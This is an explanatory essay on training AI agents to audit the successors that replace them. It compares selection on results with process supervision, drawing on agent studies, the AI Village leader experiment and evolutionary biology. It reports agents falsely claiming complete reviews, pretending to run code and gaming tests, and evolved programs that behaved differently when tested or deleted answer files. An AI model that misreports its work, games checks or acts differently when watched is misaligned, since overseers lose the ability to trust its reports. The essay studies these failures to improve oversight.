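# Training AI Agents to Audit Their Successors: Selection on Results versus Supervision of the Process

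## What successor auditing is and two ways to train it

In a *successor audit*, an AI agent checks its *successor*, the new or modified agent due to replace it, before accepting the successor. The audit ends in a *verdict* that the successor is acceptable or defective. An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that works on a task over many steps by running code, calling tools and reading the results. Developers replace agents often, and agents now do part of the replacing themselves by writing code, preparing training data and running tests. An agent and the successors descended from it form a *lineage*.

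One way to train an agent to audit well is to keep only the agents whose lineages turn out well, without looking at their audits. Another is to look at the audits and reward good checking. Selecting on results is simple and needs no expert to judge the checks, but it may favour agents that check very little and happen to get sound successors. Rewarding good checking acts on the checking itself, but it may favour checks that only look thorough to whoever judges them.

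### How one agent comes to judge another

The most direct way for an agent to create a successor is to edit its own code. The language model is surrounded by a layer of ordinary software that contains its instructions, its tools and the rules for when to try again. An agent that can edit software can also edit this layer, as self-improving coding agents do. The edited copy is a successor that needs testing before it replaces the original.

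An agent can also train a new model. *PostTrainBench* (2026) measures how well agents do this on their own. Each agent gets a target benchmark, ten hours on one H100 graphics processor, and a small base model, which has learned to predict text but makes a poor assistant. In one favourable case, GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on a test of calling software functions, while the official instruction-tuned version scored 67%.

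Training a model involves judging it, because a run produces a series of saved versions, or checkpoints, and somebody has to choose among them. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) lists evaluating checkpoints among the operations that an agent must repeat over many hours, along with planning, building data and keeping runs stable. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), the agent explicitly chooses a checkpoint. At the start of each round, it receives new results from proxy tests and selects the checkpoint that the next round of training will build on. The researchers measure general improvement on benchmarks that never appear in the agent's environment. The agent therefore picks a successor using indirect evidence, which most auditors also have to rely on.

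Agents train models for safety as well as for skill. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes how its model Claude trained other models to reduce ten categories of misbehaviour, including privacy violations, and found fixes for all ten that improved the target benchmarks. The same article calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging". Benchmarks exist for common, known failures, so good scores on them don't show that a model is sound.

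The last route is testing a finished candidate before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 compares the model with its predecessors on risks such as weapons, hacking and misuse. The results were mixed. The model did better than Claude Opus 5 in long conversations about biological weapons and worse in those about tracking and surveillance. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a set of tests someone built, so the soundness of the claim depends on those tests.

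People still decide whether to release a model, but AI systems already help with the checking. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's own review of the company's risk assessment. An automated Claude reviewer also reads proposed changes to the company's code before they go in. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 Anthropic essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reports a retspective analysis which found that this tool would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chat service if it had read every change. The share of work open to such checking is growing fast. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's model research and development in August 2026, up from none in February, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026). "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction,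 with people still supervising.

### Why handing over in steps depends on the audit

Some safety researchers expect human supervision of AI development to become too slow to matter, and they propose handing the work over to AI in steps. People would build and vet one AI system with great care. That system would build and vet a more capable one, and so on, so people would only have to judge the first system directly.

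The argument for this is an induction. Suppose the first system keeps its successor as safe as human overseers would have kept it, and each system passes on the ability to do so. Then the whole chain stays as safe as it would have been under human oversight. This is a relative claim, since human oversight might have failed too. Proponents add that the steps can be small, so each auditor examines a candidate similar to systems it already understands. They compare the process to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back to the middle after a light push.

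But a flaw in a successor gets corrected only if some agent notices it, and copies of a single model are likely to overlook the same flaws, including some that a human reviewer might have caught. Critics have a deeper objection, which is that developers can train AI systems on tasks whose answers a program or a person can check, but judging whether a new system is fit to build the next one is not such a task. Skill at checkable tasks may not carry over to it. Proponents answer that developers can also test how a system revises its views when it meets new evidence. If it does so as reasonably as the best human researchers, they argue, developers can trust it with longer work, though this argument depends on how good the tests are.

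*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, a February 2026 post from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, works through the same hope in more detail. Deferring here means letting AIs do virtually all the work of developing successors, managing other risks and making strategic decisions. The post coins the term "Basin of Good Deference" for the case in which an AI is aligned, wise and competent enough to ensure that the systems it creates are more so. (An AI is *aligned* when it pursues what its developers intend.) Later generations repair the first system's shortcomings only if it starts inside the basin, so a system there need not be perfect.

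The Redwood post expresses fair confidence that something like this basin exists, but says it is unclear how the basin works and how easy it is to enter. As the critics also argue, people cannot effectively check an AI's work on making the next handover go well, so it is hard to train an AI to do that work properly. The post leaves AIs that scheme against their developers for separate treatment, though it grants that avoiding them is a large fraction of the problem. Its guess is that, given a good start and perhaps a month's lead over outside dangers, the AIs would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks, an estimate that depends mostly on the good start.

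Staying in the basin also takes effort. Redwood Research defines the "deference-goodness tax" as the effort spent keeping each generation fit for deference, as a fraction of the effort spent making it more capable. The tax could be negligible, or it could be ten times the effort spent on capability. A developer in a race has a reason to put too little effort into this work. Selection for capable successors would push an agent in the same direction, since checking takes time away from improvement. If the checking slips, the damage could grow. Anthropic warns that the rare misalignment in today's models "could compound as the models build their successors".

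### Agents that trained and chose their own leader

A small public experiment from 2026 gives an idea of what happens when agents choose a successor. In the AI Village, agents from several companies work together, each using its own computer and talking in a shared chat. In late May, the project's organisers asked a group of them to fine-tune a leader, that is, to train an existing model further on examples they chose. The group was GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6, and Claude Opus 4.8 joined partway through. The leader would direct these agents without replacing them, so it was a successor only in a loose sense, but the agents specified, trained and tested it, and voted on whether to accept it.

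AI Village's *AIs finetune their own leader* recounts that the agents began with a model too weak to find its way around the Village and gave it 35 training examples, when hundreds or thousands are usual. AI Digest's day-by-day log of what followed was written by a language model and may contain errors. According to the log, an early version looked clean enough to submit but failed in use because it never found the tool for sending chat messages. Several versions later, the agents voted unanimously but reluctantly for the candidate with the best metrics. Once deployed, it posted raw tool commands into the chat as text. Claude Opus 4.7 concluded that the model had learned what a tool call looks like but not how to make one.

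The organisers then told the agents to start from the most capable model they could fine-tune, another Kimi K2.6, and the agents trained it on 22 examples that the existing Kimi had written in the role of an ideal leader. Candidates kept filling their answers with placeholders, and the agents blamed the training data until Claude Opus 4.8 noticed that the test never supplied the current goal. Adding one line to fix this raised a candidate's score from 0.793 to 0.927. Misleading measurements had thus led the agents first to favour a model that did not work and then to mark down one that mostly did.

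According to AI Digest's *Fine-Tuned Leader*, the agents voted to keep the final version, which stayed in the Village from 1 to 8 June. Under its direction, they spent 20 hours over five days building a dashboard of Village statistics. They could have voted the leader out at any point but never did. AI Village attributes this partly to the leader's order never to pause, which left them no time to consider how well it was leading. This was a single run with no comparison group, and nothing dangerous depended on the result, but it does show agents approving a successor based on its test scores and then discovering in use what the test had missed.

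### Rewarding results and rewarding steps

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempt with a number called the *reward*, and training adjusts the agent to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. In *evolutionary selection*, the developer copies the agents in a population that score well, usually with some changes, and discards the others. Both training methods can act only on what the score measures, so their results depend heavily on what the developer chooses to score.

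Suppose a garage inspects the brakes of used cars before selling them, and the owner wants mechanics who inspect properly. She could judge them only by sales figures and complaints. If she gives a bonus to mechanics with good numbers, this is roughly reinforcement learning. If those mechanics keep their jobs and train the apprentices while the others leave, it is closer to evolution. Both are forms of *outcome-only selection*, which keeps, copies or rewards agents by their results alone. Alternatively, she could watch the mechanics work and pay them for every wheel they take off and every brake pad they measure, whether or not the car later gives trouble. This is *process supervision*, which rewards or corrects the steps an agent takes, whatever the final result.

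A clever mechanic, or even a lazy one, can game either policy. Most of the cars have sound brakes, so a mechanic who passes them all will get few complaints for a long time and will finish more cars in a day. A mechanic can improve the figures further by sending the oldest cars to a colleague. Under the other policy, a mechanic can take off every wheel and never look at the pads. Such behaviour is called *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on the training measure without doing what the developer meant it to measure. AI Village likens its agents to a student who follows the letter of an assignment but misses the spirit. The agents had fine-tuned a leader and followed it, as the organisers asked, but had taken every shortcut they could.

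The line between the two policies depends on what counts as the result. Suppose the owner secretly includes a car with worn brakes and pays a bonus to whoever rejects it. She is rewarding the verdict, which is the result of the inspection but not of the sale. Researchers who train auditors on models with known defects do much the same. For successor auditing, outcome-only selection in its plainest form is based on how well the lineage performs after the audit, and the verdict counts only through its effect on that performance.

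### A running example

The following figures are invented to make the two policies easier to compare. Suppose that 2% of successors carry a serious defect, and that a careful auditor catches 90% of these defects while a careless one catches 10%. *Careful auditing* means checking in a way that makes the verdict depend on whether a defect is present, even when nobody scores the check. It lowers the score by 3 points out of 100, because it uses time and computing power that could otherwise go to the work that earns the score.

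A generation is one replacement of an agent by its successor. A defect gets through when the successor has one and the auditor misses it, which happens in 2% × 10% = 0.2% of generations with the careful auditor and 2% × 90% = 1.8% with the careless one. The careful agent loses 3 points in every generation, including the 98% in which the successor has no defect. The example doesn't specify how much a missed defect lowers a lineage's later score, or how many generations pass before it does.

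## Careful auditing and what only resembles it

When a successor has no serious defect, as in most generations of the running example, the careful auditor and the careless one both accept it. They differ in what they would have done with a defective successor, so a definition of careful auditing has to refer to cases that mostly did not happen.

### The definition

An agent audits its successor carefully when

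1. its verdict depends on the defect, so that it would very probably reject the successor if a defect were present and accept it if there were none;
2. its checks cover the faults that a successor of this kind is likely to have; and
3. both of these hold even when nobody scores the check.

The first condition resembles an idea in the philosophy of statistics. Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, argues that data support a claim only to the extent that the claim has passed a test that would probably have exposed it if it were false. She calls this probability the severity of the test. Severity depends on the whole procedure, so it can't be determined from the final result alone. Suppose a defective successor fails a noisy test 80% of the time. An agent that runs the test once will accept the successor 20% of the time, but an agent that runs it up to five times and stops at the first pass will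 accept it 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% of the time. Both agents can show the developer the same passing result.

The condition has two halves because an auditor can wrongly accept a successor or wrongly reject one. Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, as Oxford Bibliographies summarises it, makes the same division. Someone who knows a thing would not believe it if it were false (*sensitivity*) and would believe it if it were true (*adherence*). Here the belief is that the successor is sound. An agent that accepts every successor lacks sensitivity, and one that rejects every successor lacks adherence.

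Most philosophers now reject sensitivity as a requirement for knowledge, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*. The requirement implies that George can know he has hands and yet cannot know that he isn't the handless victim of a deceiving demon. A popular replacement is *safety*, which requires that the belief be true in all nearby situations in which he holds it. But safety suits auditing badly. George's belief that no demon is fooling him is safe because there are no demons nearby, whether or not he checked. Similarly, an agent that accepts every successor unread holds safe beliefs as long as its developers hardly ever produce a bad one. Sensitivity isolates what the auditor itself contributes, whereas an auditor can meet the safety condition through the developers' good work alone.

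The demon does show why the second condition is limited to likely faults. No audit can exclude every conceivable fault, and some philosophers think knowledge requires excluding only the relevant alternatives. In the encyclopedia's example, a person who recognises an iPhone 6S by sight must be able to tell it from an iPhone 7, but perhaps not from a counterfeit. Somebody still has to judge which faults are relevant, and can judge wrongly, as happened when the AI Village agents' early tests missed that their leader never found the chat tool. Mayo warns of a similar mistake in statistics. A single white swan refutes the claim that all swans are black, but it does little to establish that 90% of them are white. Likewise, beating one known bad version shows only that a successor lacks that version's faults.

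An example from artificial life research shows why the third condition is needed. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) recounts how Charles Ofria tried to stop a population of self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds rose anyway, because the programs had evolved to recognise the test inputs and stop copying when they encountered them. An auditor could likewise check thoroughly where it finds signs that its work will be scored and hurry through the rest. To test whether the third condition holds, a developer must therefore remove those signs.

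### Correct verdicts, blanket rejection, ability and long reports

At a defect rate of 2%, an agent that accepts every successor gives the correct verdict 98% of the time. Its accuracy is almost entirely due to the people or agents that built the successors. Financial auditing has the same problem, since any auditor can look competent when the client's books are honest. The accounting researcher Aobdia notes that the American audit regulator's inspections assess only whether the audit team did its job, so the quality of the client's original accounts doesn't distort the result. Measures based on the published accounts mix the quality of the audit with the quality of the original accounts.

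A high catch rate can also mislead. An agent that rejects nine out of ten successors at random will catch 90% of the defects, the same share as the careful auditor. To detect such an agent, a tester needs *clean successors*, which contain no deliberately planted defect. The tester can then subtract the percentage of clean successors that the agent rejects from the percentage of defective ones that it rejects. The random rejecter scores 90 − 90 = 0, and an agent that accepts everything also scores 0. A careful auditor that rejects 5% of clean successors scores 90 − 5 = 85.

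An agent may also be capable of a careful audit without carrying one out. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on five review jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service and a decision on whether to ship a payments service, with one to four defects hidden in each set of files. All the files fitted into the models' context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once), so an agent had no need to leave any out. Yet in 67.9% of runs, the agent saw none of the distinctive lines in at least one file. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the lines that revealed it, and 1.8% of the time when they had not. They could recognise most of the defects, and missed defects mainly because they had not read the relevant lines.

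Their written reports often concealed this. In 52.8% of the incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed that the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had seen at least part of every file. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed even more, 76.8%, but readers of their reports would have known not to rely on them. An honest report is therefore useful, but it does not show that the check was thorough. Smyth and colleagues designed their tasks to strain an agent's thoroughness, and they caution against applying the rates to agents' work in general.

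### Three agents with the same record

Suppose three agents have each audited 20 successors and accepted them all, and every successor turned out to be sound. If 2% of successors are defective, the probability that all 20 in a run are sound is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so these records are unsurprising.

The first agent, the checker, runs tests on each successor and bases its verdict on the results. The performer runs the same tests in the same order but accepts the successor regardless of the results. The idler accepts each successor without running any tests. Only the checker audits carefully. The table shows what a tester would see in each case.

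| What the tester looks at | Checker | Performer | Idler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past results | 20 sound successors | 20 sound successors | 20 sound successors |
| Transcript of the audit | Shows the usual tests | Shows the usual tests | Shows no tests |
| Verdict after the tester turns a passing test result into a failing one | Changes, or the agent investigates further | Stays the same | There is no test result to alter |
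| Verdict after the tester puts a defect into the successor | Changes | Stays the same | Stays the same |

A reader can identify the idler from the transcript, which records every tool call and its output, but not from the idler's own report, which may describe tests it never ran. Smyth and colleagues therefore counted a file as seen only if some of its distinctive content had appeared in a tool's output.

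Telling the checker from the performer takes an intervention, since their transcripts look alike. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) kept the agent's prompt, tools and budget fixed and altered only what its tool calls returned, so any change in the agent's answers had to come from the evidence. A tester can do the same with an audit by changing a returned pass to a fail, which will not change the performer's verdict.

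Real systems do behave like the performer. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) reports that agents may retrieve the relevant information and still act when decisive support for the action is missing. Lehman and colleagues describe an older and more extreme case, in which researchers evolved small neural networks to learn which foods were poisonous. Some networks did very well while ignoring most of their sensory input. The researchers had strictly alternated food and poison, so a network could succeed by expecting the opposite of the previous item. They fixed this by shuffling the order.

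Altering the test results can't distinguish a careful auditor from a gullible one, though, because both change their verdicts when the results change. A gullible auditor believes whatever its tools return, so its verdict is only as reliable as they are. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) measured this gullibility by feeding 14 models plausible but false output from a web search, a helper agent and a code executor. On average, the models adopted the false output more than a third of the time for every tool, and 68% of the time for web search. Some agents questioned the output in their reasoning, or even stated the right answer.

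So the tester should also keep the tools unchanged and have the successor audited twice, once with a defect and once without. This tests the dependence that the definition requires, provided the defect leaves no telltale mark. Saul Kripke made a similar point about sensitivity by imagining a countryside full of fake barns. If all the fakes happen to be green and all the real barns red, a traveller will believe he sees a red barn exactly when he does, though he has no idea that colour matters. An auditor might similarly learn to spot signs of tampering but miss natural defects.

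Accountants also require auditors to report what they find. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, cite a 1981 definition of audit quality as the joint probability that an auditor discovers a breach and reports it. An agent that discovers 95% of defects and reports 60% of those has a catch rate of 57%. A reader who looked only at the tests in its transcript might still be impressed, because the agent finds most defects and only later omits 40% of them from its verdict.

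### How many generations it takes to see a difference

Without interventions, a developer could try to identify the careful auditor by waiting for defects to occur naturally. In the running example, the pass rate, which is the share of generations in which no defect gets through, is 99.8% for the careful auditor and 98.2% for the careless one. The developer must observe enough generations to distinguish this difference of 1.6 percentage points from chance.

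A common rule of thumb asks for a difference of more than two standard errors, where the standard error is the typical size of the chance variation in the measured difference. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, with probability *p*, the variance of a single observation is *p*(1 − *p*):

- careful auditor: 0.998 × 0.002 = 0.001996
- careless auditor: 0.982 × 0.018 = 0.017676
- sum: 0.019672

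If the developer observes *n* generations of each auditor, the standard error of the difference is √(0.019672 / *n*). The difference exceeds two standard errors when

0.016 > 2 × √(0.019672 / *n*), which means *n* > 4 × 0.019672 / 0.016² ≈ 307.

The developer thus needs about 310 generations for each auditor. At one replacement a month, that would take almost 26 years.

Even 310 generations is an optimistic estimate. At that number, the expected difference only just reaches the threshold, so the measured difference will fall short about half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the developer would need roughly 600 generations of each auditor. The formula is also rough for such rare events, since over 310 generations the careful auditor misses 0.6 defects on average and the careless one misses 5.6. The calculation assumes that every missed defect shows up in the results and that the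 developer can trace it to the right audit.

A careless auditor can look good for a long time. The chance that it lets no defect through in 38 generations is 0.982³⁸, or about 50%. Planted defects can expose it much sooner, because the developer doesn't have to wait for a bad successor to turn up. The performer and the idler can't be told apart by results over any number of generations, because they accept exactly the same successors.

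### Good results without the work behind them

In an essay on automating AI safety research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes output-focused evaluation, which examines a product, from process-focused evaluation, which examines whatever produced it. A reader who wants to know whether a new string theory textbook is accurate could check its equations or ask who wrote it and how. Most evaluation does some of both. Carlsmith argues that the process matters more as the output becomes harder to judge, because the evaluator then has to predict how an AI that did well on checkable work will behave on work that nobody can check properly. A verdict on a successor is often work of this uncheckable kind, especially when the defect would only show up generations later.

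Checking only the output can fail even on simple tasks. GenProg is an evolutionary program that repairs faulty software by producing many variants and breeding from those that pass the most tests. Lehman and colleagues describe its attempt to fix a sorting program whose tests checked whether the numbers it returned were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed the tests because an empty list has nothing out of order.

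In other experiments they describe, programs earned a higher score the closer their output came to the correct answers, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many programs got perfect scores at once, although they were plainly broken. One of them had deleted the answer files, and without those files the scoring code gave full marks to that program and all its competitors, so the scores no longer showed how good any program was. The researchers found the cause by inspecting the programs, and fixing problems like this one eventually led to programs that worked.

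Current agents do the same thing in less absurd ways. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (*Beyond Task Completion*, 2026) re-examined the successes of three models on a benchmark of customer service tasks for an airline and a shop. Between 27% and 78% of the successes, depending on the model and the setting, involved at least one violation, such as breaking the company's policy or inventing a price. A language model identified the violations, and the researchers checked all 131 airline cases by hand, confirming about 94% or more for each model. On the shop tasks, Mistral-Large-3 succeeded 68% of the time and Kimi-K2-Thinking 61%. When only successes without violations were counted, Mistral's rate fell to 16% and Kimi's to 27%. A developer who chose between the two by results alone would therefore have kept the agent that broke the rules more often.

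Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, looked at skipped steps directly. They wrote checklists of required steps for 20 research questions, with 133 items in total, and had language models check the full transcripts of three agents against them. One question was how many points the drivers over 28 had scored in a particular Formula 1 race. GPT-4.1 gave the right answer, 46, but added up the points itself instead of running code, as the checklist required, and scored 84 out of 100 for compliance. GPT-4.1-mini followed the steps almost perfectly and scored 97, but got the answer wrong. The third agent, o3-mini, never looked up the race calendar, pretended to run code, and also got the answer wrong.

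The study is small, and adding a few numbers without a calculator is hardly reckless. On the 15 questions from a public benchmark, o3-mini complied far less than GPT-4.1-mini but answered more correctly, 40% against 33%, a difference of one question. The more serious limitation for auditing is that most of the checklist records only whether a step took place. The performer would get full marks for running its tests, and an agent trained on such a checklist might learn to hide the steps it skips.

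### Whether a habit matters if the results are the same

A sceptic could agree with all this and still ask why it matters. If the checker and the idler have both accepted 20 sound successors, the successors are equally sound, and the checker has only done more work.

Linda Zagzebski raised the same objection in the theory of knowledge. She argued that if an espresso tastes good, it makes no difference whether the machine that made it is reliable, and likewise a true belief gains nothing from having come from a reliable method. Goldman and Olsson (2009), in *Reliabilism and the Value of Knowledge*, answer that reliability matters for the next cup, because unless the first good espresso was luck, the machine is likely to make another.

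In the running example, the careful and the careless auditor may have identical records today, with no failures. Over the next 50 generations, though, the chance that at least one defect gets through is about 10% (1 − 0.998⁵⁰) for the careful auditor and about 60% (1 − 0.982⁵⁰) for the careless one.

Goldman and Olsson's answer depends on four empirical conditions. The same kind of problem has to come up again, the method has to remain available, its user has to keep using it, and it has to stay reliable in similar cases. A lineage easily meets the first, since every replacement calls for another audit. The others are less certain. A successor may not inherit the auditor's habits, and checks that worked on one generation may miss new kinds of fault in a more capable one. Where these conditions fail, careful auditing now gives little reason to expect reliable audits later. The sceptic is also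 right about a lineage that never produces a defective successor, since the 3 points per generation bring no benefit there.

The condition about continued use causes another problem. According to Goldman and Olsson, people tend to reuse a method that has given them no trouble. But after 20 sound successors, skipping the audit has given the idler no trouble either. It has as much reason to keep skipping audits as the checker has to keep doing them, and a developer who sees only the results has as much reason to copy the idler as the checker.

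## How strongly selection on results favours a checking habit

Skipping audits does the idler no harm until one of its successors is defective. Its lineage then does worse, which gives a developer who keeps the lineages with the best results a reason to drop it. Biology offers a way to estimate how strong this selection is, because organisms do something much like auditing when they check the copies of the DNA that they pass on.

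### Accurate copying as an inherited habit

When a cell copies its DNA, enzymes proofread the new strand and repair mistakes. The mistakes they miss are mutations, and most of those that affect the organism harm it. In 1937 the geneticist Alfred Sturtevant asked why natural selection had not reduced the mutation rate to zero, and remarked that "no answer seems possible at present".

The parallel with auditing is fairly close. The offspring corresponds to the successor, proofreading and repair to the audit, and a harmful mutation to a missed defect. Offspring also inherit the genes for repair, so a lineage that copies its DNA inaccurately tends to keep doing so.

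In *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast*, Liu and Zhang (2021) distinguish two ways selection acts on copying accuracy. *First-order selection* acts on a trait through its effect on the organism that has it. Proofreading and repair take time and energy (the *cost of fidelity*), so first-order selection favours doing less of both. *Second-order selection* acts on a trait through the mutations it causes or prevents. It usually favours accuracy, since most of these mutations are harmful, but occasionally a helpful mutation gives an advantage to the inaccurate lineage that produced it.

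In the running example, the careful auditor loses 3 points for its fidelity. The second-order benefit is keeping defects out. This benefit comes later than the loss, and only when a defect would otherwise have got through.

Biologists disagree about how much organisms in nature lose by copying their genes more accurately. Experiments on several viruses have found that faster copying comes with more errors. Liu and Zhang lowered the mutation rate of yeast by 42% by deleting the gene *PSP2*, but cells without it are worse at recycling their own parts and grow more slowly under some conditions. However, Sung, Ackerman and colleagues (2016) point out in *Evolution of the Insertion-Deletion Mutation Rate Across the Tree of Life* that cells can copy more accurately without dividing much more slowly, and that bacteria combine fast division with low mutation rates.

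### Harm, association time and chance

Suppose a variant of a repair gene lets through Δ*U* more harmful mutations per generation than the usual version. Each mutation lowers its carrier's fitness, meaning its expected number of offspring relative to the rest of the population, by a fraction *s*. Each also stays in the same line of descent as the variant for *t* generations, which is the association time. At any moment, then, carriers of the variant have about *t* × Δ*U* extra mutations, and the selection against the variant is roughly

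*s* × *t* × Δ*U*.

The same product gives the advantage of a variant that prevents Δ*U* mutations.

Sexual reproduction has a large effect on *t*. In a sexual species, a mutation on a different chromosome from the repair gene has a 50% chance of being separated from it each time the organism reproduces, so Sung and colleagues set *t* at about 2. *The Evolutionary Interplay of Somatic and Germline Mutation Rates* reports an earlier, lower estimate by the geneticist Michael Lynch. He estimated that selection against a careless variant is about equal to the harm from one generation's new mutations, because most of the earlier ones have already been separated from it.

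In an asexual species, the whole genome passes on as one piece, so a harmful mutation stays with the careless gene until selection eliminates its carriers. This takes roughly 1/*s* generations, so if *s* is 0.01, *t* is about 100. A variant that adds one harmful mutation per thousand offspring then has a disadvantage of 0.01 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.001 in the asexual species, which is fifty times its disadvantage of 0.01 × 2 × 0.001 = 0.00002 in the sexual one.

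Luck also affects which gene variants spread. Some organisms leave many offspring and others none for reasons unrelated to their genes, so the frequency of a variant changes partly at random, which biologists call *genetic drift*. In a population of *N* organisms with a single copy of each gene, a new variant that makes no difference still has a chance of about 1/*N* of taking over. If a variant's advantage is much smaller than 1/*N*, its chance is barely higher. Here *N* is the *effective population size*, the size of an idealised population with the same amount of drift, which is often far below the actual number of organisms.

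### The drift barrier and its critics

Improvements in accuracy bring diminishing returns. Halving a rate of 0.1 harmful mutations per generation prevents 0.05 of them, whereas halving a rate of 0.01 prevents only 0.005. Eventually *s* × *t* × Δ*U* drops below 1/*N*, and selection can no longer promote the next improvement. The calculations in *Fixation probability of rare nonmutator and evolution of mutation rates* show that as harmful mutations become rarer, the chance that a more accurate variant takes over falls gradually towards 1/*N*. According to the *drift-barrier hypothesis*, mutation rates in nature are about as low as selection can push them before chance outweighs selection.

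The hypothesis predicts that species with larger populations copy their DNA more accurately. Sung and colleagues tested this on seven bacteria and eight more complex organisms, whose effective population sizes ranged from about 20,000 for humans to nearly 480 million for the cholera bacterium. They counted insertions and deletions of DNA because estimates of population size already rely on the rate of single-letter substitutions, and using that rate again would have made the comparison partly circular. On logarithmic scales, population size accounted for 89% of the variation in the number of insertions and deletions per genome.

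They also estimated that, with *s* at 0.01 and *t* at 2, a new variant in most of these species must lower the rate of insertions and deletions by more than about 0.1% to 1% for selection to promote it. They caution that nobody knows *s* and *t* well, and that changes to a finely tuned repair system are more likely to make it worse than better, which would keep mutation rates above the calculated minimum.

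Liu and Zhang object that mutation rates are much too high for the drift-barrier hypothesis. They started 96 lines of yeast and repeatedly cut each one down to a single randomly chosen cell, so that mutations accumulated with very little selection. If selection had already pushed yeast close to the lowest mutation rate it could reach, random mutations should almost always have raised the rate. Of the 44 lines in their final comparison, 19 had significantly higher rates than the original strain, but 13 had significantly lower ones, and 10 of those had fallen by at least half. They estimate that yeast's mutation rate is over 3,000 times the drift barrier, and conclude that something, most probably the disadvantages of copying DNA more accurately, keeps it that high.

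Bacteria could also have lower mutation rates than they normally do. Green, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *Antimutator and Mutational Spectrum Effects Can Combine to Reduce Evolutionary Potential*, tested ten strains of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, each lacking one gene of the same family. Four had mutation rates 1.8 to 4.5 times lower than normal, although the 4.5-fold figure is an uncertain extrapolation.

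Defenders of the hypothesis include Wei, Ho and colleagues (2022), who reply in *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum* that the yeast lines accumulated an unnatural mix of mutations because Liu and Zhang had disabled a repair gene to speed up the experiment. They add that the hypothesis predicts rates that vary around the barrier by at least several-fold instead of staying at it. Several-fold variation would not explain a 3,000-fold gap, but the size of the gap also depends on uncertain estimates. A recent review, *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* (de Manuel, Przeworski and colleagues, 2026), finds the hypothesis consistent with the broad contrast between single-celled organisms and vertebrates, but less clearly able to explain the differences among vertebrates.

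Which account is right matters little for auditing, because on both accounts selection stops improving the checks while errors are still getting through. The remaining benefit of better checks is either too small to distinguish from luck or no longer outweighs their drawbacks.

### The running example with numbers

A defect gets past the careful auditor in 0.2% of generations and past the careless one in 1.8%, so Δ*U* is 0.016. Suppose that a missed defect reduces the lineage's score to zero in every generation that counts, which makes *s* equal to 1. The benefit of careful auditing is then 0.016 for each generation counted, while the auditing itself lowers the score by 0.03.

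- If only the next generation counts (*t* = 1), careful auditing gains 0.016 and costs 0.03, so it loses by 0.014.
- At *t* = 0.03 / 0.016, or about 1.9, it breaks even.
- If three generations count (*t* = 3), it gains 0.048 and wins by 0.018.

The auditors and the defects are the same in these cases, so the outcome depends on *t*, how long a successor's results count for or against the agent that audited it. In biology, *t* follows from how a species reproduces, but a developer can choose it for AI agents, for instance by scoring them on their descendants' results.

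The break-even point also depends heavily on how common and serious the defects are. The table gives the association time above which selection favours careful auditing, with the effort of care and both catch rates unchanged.

| Share of successors with a defect | A missed defect costs the whole score | It costs half the score | It costs a tenth of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 19 generations | 38 | 188 |
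| 2% | 1.9 | 3.8 | 19 |
| 10% | 0.4 | 0.8 | 3.8 |

A figure below 1 means that selection favours careful auditing even when only the next generation counts. Selection on results alone is therefore enough to favour real checking when defects are frequent and crippling, but not when they are rare or mild. It also gives too little weight to some catastrophic defects, because a lineage can lose no more than its whole score, however much harm the defect does to everyone else.

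Even when checking gives a net advantage, chance can outweigh it in a small population. At *t* = 3, the careful auditor's net advantage of 0.018 exceeds 1/*N* only in populations of more than about 55 agents. In a population of 20, where 1/*N* is 0.05, chance would largely decide which auditor's descendants remained. At *t* = 2, the net advantage is 0.002, so the population would need more than 500 agents. These thresholds assume that agents are copied as organisms reproduce in the biological model. A developer who scores each agent on only a few tasks adds further noise, while one who tests each agent many times and reliably copies the best can select for the careful auditor in a smaller population.

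The calculation also assumes that a successor inherits its predecessor's auditing habits, and that damage begins at once and shows up in the score. If a defect stays hidden for the first two of three counted generations, only one generation of damage counts, and the careful auditor again gains only 0.016 in return for the 0.03 it gives up. The calculation adds up the losses from separate defects, although a lineage can lose its whole score only once, but this makes little difference at such low defect rates. It also ignores sound successors that the careful auditor wrongly rejects. Counting them would increase what the careful auditor gives up.

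### Where agents differ from genes

A gene for better repair arises by accident, and selection promotes it only after its benefits have appeared. An agent, by contrast, can reason about the future, so it might audit carefully because it expects a defective successor to cause trouble in five generations, even if nobody has ever selected it for doing so. It may also have learned from human writing that engineers ought to test their work. The formula therefore estimates how strongly selection favours a habit, but not how careful the agents are to begin with.

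Foresight can also work against the developer. An agent that realises only its next successor's score counts can work out, as in the calculation above, that a careful audit isn't worthwhile. Selection among genes would need many generations to reach the same result.

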